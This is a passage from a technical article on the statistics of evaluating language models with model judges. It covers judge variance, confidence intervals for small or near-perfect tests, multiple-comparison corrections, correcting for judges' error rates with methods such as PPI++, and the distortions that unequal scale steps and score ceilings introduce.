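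The study also includes a real case similar to the invented one. Five models answered MT-Bench's questions and graded all the answers from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five judges, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.75 and GPT-5.2 scored 8.72. Gemini's lead was 0.11, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.19 with four of the judges and −0.47 with the fifth, GPT-5.2 itself. The standard deviation of the lead was 0.25 across all five judges but only 0.03 without GPT-5.2. A standard deviation of 0.10 is therefore plausible, but it can be much too low if even one judge is unusual.

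Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score to the choice of judge. The figure is so high partly because it includes judges' leniency, much of which cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Across judges, Gemini's average score had a standard deviation of 0.66, while its lead over GPT-5.2 had a standard deviation of 0.25.

Messing measured similar effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. With three judges and 141 responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt mattered little on average, but its effect differed between judges, which added 12.4%. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones.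 These figures are for average scores, so the correction for a gap between two models may be smaller.

Messing also tested whether confidence intervals allow for the choice of judge. Three judges, each with five judging prompts, graded 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better. Messing repeatedly drew samples of these pairs, calculated an ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt, and checked whether it contained the average over all 15 combinations. With 100 pairs, the interval contained the average at a rate close to the intended 95%. With 2,000, the rate fell to 78%, because the interval had narrowed around one judge's result. Intervals that allowed for the choice of judge and prompt contained the average at least 95% of the time. The test compared intervals only with the judges' own average, so it doesn't show whether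 the judges were right.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers from nine models. The rank correlation between each judge's ordering of the models and that of human voters ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Voters clearly preferred one model in 23 pairings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reliably picked the voters' choice in 22 of these with only 25 verdicts per pairing. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably pick the voters' choice in 16 of them, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts).

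The choice of judge doesn't always matter this much. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which has judges apply rubrics to AI tutors' answers, three judges ranked 11 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. Judges that agree this closely can still order neighboring models differently.

Rerunning the same judge is no substitute for adding another. Huang and colleagues found that the variance in scores was about 13 times as large between judges as between runs of one judge.

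### Narrow scores and tight intervals

When nearly all scores lie between 8 and 10, their standard deviation is small, and so is the margin of error. But if the judge has compressed the scores, the gap between the models has shrunk too, so even a margin of ±0.12 on a 1–10 scale may be too wide to detect it. Whether an evaluation can detect the gap depends on the gap's size relative to its standard error, not to the width of the scale.

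Suppose the variance of 0.8 in the invented test consists of 0.3 from the judge's inconsistency and 0.5 from real differences in quality. The table shows what happens if the judge halves every difference in quality.

| | Gap | Margin | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.150 | ±0.12 | 2.4 |
| Quality differences and judge's error both halved | 0.075 | ±0.06 | 2.4 |
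| Quality differences halved, judge's error unchanged | 0.075 | ±0.09 | 1.6 |

The margin narrows in both cases, and the evidence for A never gets stronger. If the judge's error doesn't shrink too, A's lead stops being significant.

In the MT-Bench scores collected by Zhu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, as a judge, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 9.06 and the small Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 8.39. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same two models 9.62 and 7.16. Calculated from the published margins, without pairing, the gaps are 0.67 ± 0.17 for Llama and 2.46 ± 0.30 for Gemini. Gemini separated the two models more clearly despite its wider margin, with a gap of about 16 standard errors compared with about 8 for Llama.

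Nor does a small standard error detect a ceiling, because answers that all score 10 have no variation left to measure.

### Few prompts and nearly perfect scores

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which approximately describes averages of many independent scores. The approximation is poor for small samples, especially when nearly every answer passes. If a model passes all 20 prompts in a test, the usual formula gives a pass rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero, although the model could easily fail the next prompt. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

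In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests where they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the observed scores, had the same problem. For pass rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals that start by assuming every pass rate is equally likely. They also provide a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

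Even 200 prompts can be too few near the ceiling. Suppose A and B get the same pass/fail verdict on 195 prompts, and A passes the other five while B fails them. Only those five prompts provide evidence about which model is better. If the models were equally good, all five would favor the same model 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. The usual paired formula nevertheless puts A ahead by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.7, which excludes zero. Significance would require at least six prompts with different verdicts, even if they all favored the same model.

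For rating scales, a team can compare two models with a permutation test, which the free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides. If the models are equally good, each difference between their scores could equally have had the opposite sign. The software randomly flips the signs thousands of times and counts how often the average gap is at least as large as the observed one.

No formula can correct for a rare failure that didn't occur in the test. Suppose a model normally scores about 9, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but gives a dangerous answer that scores 1 on 2% of prompts. These failures lower its true average by 0.16. A test with 50 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of them. In that case, the margin of error would be only ±0.14, and the interval would usually miss the true average. A team that cares about such failures needs many more prompts or a set designed to provoke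 them.

### Comparing many models

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a team that compares two equally good models will wrongly find a difference in one test out of 20. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, so a team that tests every pair should expect nine or ten false differences.

Holm's correction limits the chance of reporting even one false difference to 5%. For every pair of models, the team calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/*m* to count as significant, the next below 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. At the first p-value that fails, the team stops and treats that gap and all the remaining ones as not significant.

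In the invented test, A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.018. If the team also tested a model C, there would be three pairs, and the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0167 to count as significant. If C scored about the same as A and B, A's lead over B would not be significant. If C were far worse than both, the two comparisons with C would pass first, and A's lead over B would only have to meet the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

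Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, were not significant after correcting for all 36 pairs. The analysis was unpaired because only the averages were public. A paired analysis might have separated more of the models.

A leaderboard can also report a range of possible ranks for each model. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes how to derive these ranges from Holm's correction. If three of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and ten are significantly worse, its rank is between 4th and 10th. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that ranges corrected for all pairs remain valid even when a reader picks out the most interesting models after seeing the results. It also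 suggests setting a minimum gap that matters in practice, such as 2 percentage points, because a large enough test can detect trivial differences.

Unreported comparisons cause the same problem, and readers can't correct for them. Before Meta released Llama 4, it tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. The best of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level by luck. Messing estimates that a developer who publishes only the best of 27 could gain 10 Elo points when people vote, given the number of votes a new model typically has at launch. The gain is 41 points when one judge with one judging prompt replaces the voters, and 7 when three judges with five prompts do. The noise in human voting shrinks as votes accumulate, but a single judge's biases remain, and a developer can choose the variant that happens to benefit from them.

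## Errors that more data do not remove

Suppose a team grades enough prompts to be confident that model A's average score is higher than model B's under the same judge. The team can conclude that A is better only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers, the steps of the scale are equal, and the scale hasn't cut off either model's scores. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that one of these conditions fails. If one does, grading more prompts only narrows the interval around an incorrect estimate of the gap between the models.

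### A judge that errs more on one model

The problem is easiest to see with pass/fail verdicts. A judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers it fails. If a fraction θ of a model's answers are good, the judge reports a pass rate of

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The first term is the good answers the judge passes, and the second is the bad answers it passes. Suppose 94% of A's answers are good and 90% of B's are.

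| Judge | Reported for B | Reported for A | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95% and specificity 70% on both models | 88.5% | 91.1% | A by 2.6 points |
| The same, except specificity 40% on B's answers | 91.5% | 91.1% | B by 0.4 points |

In the first row, the judge's errors shrink A's lead from 4 points to 2.6 but leave A ahead. They multiply the lead by Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0.65 here. *J* has the same effect as the slope of a judge that compresses a rating scale. In the second row, the judge passes 60% of B's bad answers instead of 30%, which adds 3 points to B's pass rate and puts the worse model ahead. With enough prompts, B's lead would be statistically significant.

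A judge can miss more of model B's mistakes than model A's without favoring B. B's mistakes may just be harder to spot, as when B invents a plausible dose and A an absurd one. Researchers can also mistake uncertainty for favoritism. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be biased towards itself, or it may be unsure because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared such cases with a baseline for uncertainty on 37,448 queries and found that only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained significant. Unequal errors still distort a comparison of two models just as much, whatever their cause.

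When the true gap between two versions of a system is small, a small difference in the judge's error rates on them can reverse the measured result. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's answers. The judge's ordinary errors shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points, and the lower sensitivity then subtracts 1.95 points (3% of 65%), so the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

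Ratings can have the same problem. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw output from a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a finished program, with versions that a model had cleaned up. A judge and a human both preferred the cleaned-up version in nearly all of 20 pairs, but the average gap between the judge's scores for the two versions was 2.8 times the human's. Almost all of that difference came from their scores for the raw output. With only one human rater, it isn't clear whose scores were wrong, but a rank correlation would not have shown the disagreement.

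### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for the true pass rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For B in the first row, this gives (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65, or 90%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a sample of answers that humans have also graded, and their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both those estimates and the test.

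The same judge can overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. A judge that passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity) overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. As models improve, they give fewer bad answers that the judge can pass by mistake and more good answers that it can wrongly fail.

Human grades are expensive, so a team may want to estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the human-graded sample has a different share of good answers from the test. But this requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is good, and in the second row of the table they also depend on which model wrote it. If the team corrects B's 91.5% with the judge's error rates on A's answers, it gets 94.6%, and B's false lead grows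 from 0.4 points to 0.6. The lead grows because dividing by *J*, which restores a gap that the judge has shrunk, also magnifies any error in the gap.

### A near-tie and a reversed ranking

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on math and biology questions with known answers. Two judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen is ahead.

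| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Corrected, shared error rates | Corrected, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

In math, Qwen and Gemma were almost equally accurate, but both judges' raw verdicts put Qwen significantly ahead. In biology, Gemma was more accurate, yet the raw verdicts again put Qwen significantly ahead. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates made the result worse for both judges in both subjects.

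Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but in biology the intervals became too wide to be useful. With Mistral as the judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones (*J* was 0.09 for Mistral and 0.18 for Gemma 4), and dividing by a *J* that close to zero makes any estimate unstable.

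The last column uses PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ(judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose humans pass 92% of a sample of B's answers, and the judge passes 93% of that sample but only 91.5% of all B's answers. The sample was probably a little better than average. With λ at 0.4, the estimate drops by 0.4 times the judge's 1.5-point gap, from 92% to 91.4%. The method chooses λ to minimize random error, so if the judge's grades don't separate good answers from bad, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades. In Fiedler's study, PPI++ gave estimates close to the true values in math and ranked the right model first in biology, though it greatly overstated Gemma's lead.

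Fiedler recommends comparing *J* for the two models before using the same error rates for both. The difference in *J* was clear in biology, but in math it was small enough to be chance. Sharing error rates can be unsafe even when *J* is equal. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70% on A's answers, and 80% and 85% on B's. *J* is 0.65 for both, but if 90% of each model's answers are good, the judge rates 88.5% of A's answers as good and 73.5% of B's. A team therefore needs to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

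### Steps of unequal size

Averaging scores treats the step from 4 to 5 as worth the same as the step from 3 to 4. Suppose model A gets fifty 5s and fifty 3s, while model B gets ninety 4s and ten 3s. A leads by 4.0 to 3.9. If the top step is worth only half as much as the one below it, a 5 counts as 4.5, and B leads by 3.9 to 3.75. The ranking reverses whenever the top step is worth less than 80% of the step below. More prompts with the same pattern of scores would not help, because they would show more precisely how often each model gets a 5, but not how much a 5 is worth.

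A team can check whether its result depends on the spacing between score levels by comparing the share of scores at or above each level.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 or 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Scores of 5 | 50% | 0% |

Each model has the larger share in one row, so the team has to decide whether it prefers a model that is often excellent and often mediocre or one that is reliably good. If one model had the larger share in every row, it would lead however the team valued the steps.

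In the invented test of 200 prompts, A's lead of 0.15 could come from scoring one point higher on 30 prompts and tying on the rest. A would then lead however much each step on the scale was worth. The lead could also come from 115 one-point wins and 85 one-point losses. If the wins were mostly 10s against 9s and the losses mostly 7s against 8s, B would lead whenever the step from 9 to 10 was worth less than about three-quarters of the step from 7 to 8.

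The size of a result can depend on the scale even when its direction does not. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) calculated how much of a gap on a benchmark did not appear on real data. The result was 78.5% when the gap was measured in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as the share of remaining errors a model removed.

### Ordinal models

Ordinal scores have a meaningful order, but the steps between them may be unequal. Psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke warned in 2018 that treating such scores as ordinary measurements distorts estimates and can reverse them. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) applies this warning to model judges.

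An ordinal model, such as the many-facet Rasch model, divides quality into levels at thresholds. The analysis estimates the thresholds' positions from the scores, so the levels can differ in width.

For ratings, Katoch and colleagues use the Rasch model itself. They combine it with a Bradley–Terry model of pairwise verdicts that includes some of the judge's biases:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), where *x* = θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B

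Here θ is a model's ability, γ is the judge's preference for one position, and λ is the judge's extra liking for a particular model. A fit to MT-Bench, with another term for length, gave an estimate of 0.41 logits for GPT-4's preference for models from its own developer. With that preference, GPT-4 would pick such a model's answer over an equally good answer from another developer's model about 60% of the time. The corrected ranking ordered about a tenth of all pairs of models differently from the ordinary one.

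That estimate is open to doubt. If GPT-4 made all the judgments, its verdicts alone can't show whether it favored OpenAI's models or those models were better. Showing that would take other judges, human grades or an assumption. A correction for favoritism should lower the favored models' estimated abilities, but the paper reports that models from the judge's developer received the largest upward corrections. Judges also don't always favor models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, Google's Gemma 4 underrated Google's Gemma 3 compared with Qwen.

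An ordinal model also replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about the shape of the variation in quality, often a bell curve. It can't determine how much a user gains when an answer goes from a 4 to a 5. A good fit doesn't show that the scale measures quality, so Guerra and colleagues check such a model against answers known to be right or wrong. If the judge can't reliably separate those, the estimates may mean little even if they are mathematically stable.

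### Scores that stop at the end of the scale

Suppose a new prompt improves two models' answers equally, by the equivalent of 2 points on a ten-point scale. The stronger model's score can rise only from 9 to 10, while the weaker model's rises from 6 to 8. The measured gains are 1 and 2, so the prompt appears to help the weaker model twice as much, although it helps both equally.

A comparison of two changes like this is called a difference in differences. Researchers use it to test whether a training method helps one model more than another, or whether a judge's bias affects one group of answers more than another. Yamauchi (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the standard version assumes a linear scale, which isn't appropriate for ratings, and develops a version for ordinal scores.

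Ratings can produce the same illusion even when no answer exceeds the top of the scale, because an improvement changes a rating only when it moves the answer across a threshold between scores. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and the judge gives 10% of them a 3, 60% a 4 and 30% a 5. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations raises the average by about 0.15 points. If the same judge gives 5s to 90% of a stronger model's answers, the same improvement raises that model's average by only about 0.04 points.

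*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which each attribute added a fixed amount to the underlying score, regardless of the other attributes. After the scores were rounded to whole numbers and cut off at the ends of the scale, a statistical test found effects that depended on combinations of attributes more often than its intended 5% false-alarm rate in 19 of 20 settings. The test was working correctly, because the rounded scores did contain these combined effects even though the underlying scores did not.

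A cutoff can also put the wrong model ahead. Suppose half of model A's answers are worth 12 and half are worth 7, for an average of 9.5, while all of model B's are worth 9. On a ten-point scale, A's 12s are recorded as 10s, so A's average falls to 8.5 and B ranks higher.

Sometimes a judge stops using part of the scale, which compresses its scores into a narrower range. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, with higher scores for more encouragement. One judge gave the control conversations an average of 0.29, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.21. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), but they produced different results in the study's main tests, which compared each chatbot's scores in risky and control conversations. In one set of eight comparisons, six were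 significant with the first judge and four with the second. In another set of 24, one comparison had a negative effect with the first judge and eight did with the second.

The paper calls this a floor effect. A floor can shrink an increase to zero, but if the risky conversations only ever raise a chatbot's score, a floor alone can't turn that increase into a decrease. The negative effects therefore suggest that the second judge also read the rubric differently. The paper's suspected explanation is that this judge applied a clause about context to all behaviors, though the clause was written for only one group of them.

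Statisticians sometimes use a Tobit model for scores that may have hit a limit. It treats a 10 as "10 or more" and uses the pattern of lower scores to estimate how far above 10 the capped scores would have gone. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one on people's survey answers and found no evidence that a ceiling had hidden changes in attitude. If model A gets 10s on 40% of its answers and model B on 35%, and both sets of scores would follow bell curves of the same width without the limit, A is ahead by about 0.13 standard deviations. But that figure depends on the shape of the curve above 10, where there are no scores to check it against. Harder prompts or more demanding criteria would provide direct evidence of the difference.

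### Adding judges

More judges help only if their errors differ. If each judge's error in the gap has variance *s*² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average over *k* judges has an error variance of

*s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

Averaging five judges cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0). At *r* = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and even a hundred reduce it less than two independent judges would.

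Fiedler's biology test shows how little a second judge may add. The two judges came from different developers, but their raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Averaging the verdicts puts Gemma 12.1 points behind, which is still the wrong ranking. The judges' agreement could easily have made the result look more trustworthy. A team that estimated uncertainty from the spread between them would have got a small figure and missed the error of about 17 points that both judges shared.

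Agreement between judges can't show whether their errors are correlated, since accurate judges also agree. A team has to subtract human grades from each judge's scores and see whether the remaining differences rise and fall together.

### Shrinking scores to limit bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a mathematical limit on how much bias can move a judge's scores. Their method has four steps:

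1. Have the judge score the answers.
2. Change the answers in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting them, and measure how much the scores typically change.
3. Pull all the scores toward a central value, which shrinks those changes.
4. Add a limited amount of random noise.

This guarantees that such a change will move the scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ with probability at most δ. In one version, the typical change must be smaller than τ divided by √(2/δ). For a tolerance of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, that limit is about 0.035, so the scores of a judge that is sensitive to formatting have to be shrunk a lot. On Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings across four judges.

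Multiplying every score by the same factor shrinks the bias and the real difference between two models equally, so the comparison is no fairer. If formatting adds 1 point to model A's average and A's real lead is 0.5, multiplying every score by 0.1 reduces the bias to 0.1 and the real lead to 0.05. The bias is now small enough to meet a strict tolerance, but it is still twice as large as the real lead. A high correlation with the original ranking doesn't show that the bias is gone, because the original ranking contained it too. Adding noise doesn't help to meet the guarantee, because two sets of scores with separate noise are further apart on average than without it. The method therefore sets a maximum for the noise, not a minimum.

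The guarantee also covers only the kinds of change the team has tested, or others with effects no larger. It applies to a change in one answer at a time, but a model's habitual style may affect all 500 of its answers. The second step is useful on its own because it shows a team how much formatting affects its judge's scores.

### Adding human grades

Human grades can reveal errors that all the judges share if people grade answers from both models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) warn that uncalibrated scores can reverse a ranking entirely. They calibrate a judge on a small set of trusted grades, then use another small set to check whether the calibration holds for each model or setting.

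A regression can make the same check. The UK's AI Security Institute proposes one that predicts each score from the type of grader and the properties of the answer, such as its length and the model that wrote it. Adding a term for the combination of grader type and answering model would show whether the judge is more generous to A than people are. Maia Polo and colleagues provide tests for gaps between human and model judgments, which can show whether the judge gives extra credit for a feature such as length.

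A small set of human grades can reveal a large bias but can't show which of two closely matched models is better. Suppose the judge that catches 70% of A's bad answers and 40% of B's has graded an unlimited number of answers, and humans grade separate random samples of each model's answers. The table compares three ways to estimate A's true lead of 4 points.

| Method | Margin with 200 human grades per model | Human grades per model to detect the lead 80% of the time |
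|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±5.3 points | About 720 |
| Correction with separate error rates | ±11.4 points | About 3,300 |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 points | About 570 |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and then divides by a small *J*. PPI++ does better than human grades alone, but even with unlimited judge verdicts it reduces the human grading needed by only about a fifth. A more accurate judge would reduce it much more. Lee and colleagues also make the correction more efficient by first grading a small pilot sample and then choosing how many good and bad answers to add.

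Ratings on a 1–10 scale have the same difficulty. To check A's lead of 0.15, people could grade both models' answers to some of the 200 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. For each prompt, they would subtract the gap between the models' human scores from the gap between their judge scores. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 30 prompts would measure the judge's average bias toward A to within ±0.43. That would be enough to detect a one-point bias, but a bias of only 0.15 would produce the whole lead. Measuring the bias to within ±0.15 would take about 250 prompts, more than the original test contained.
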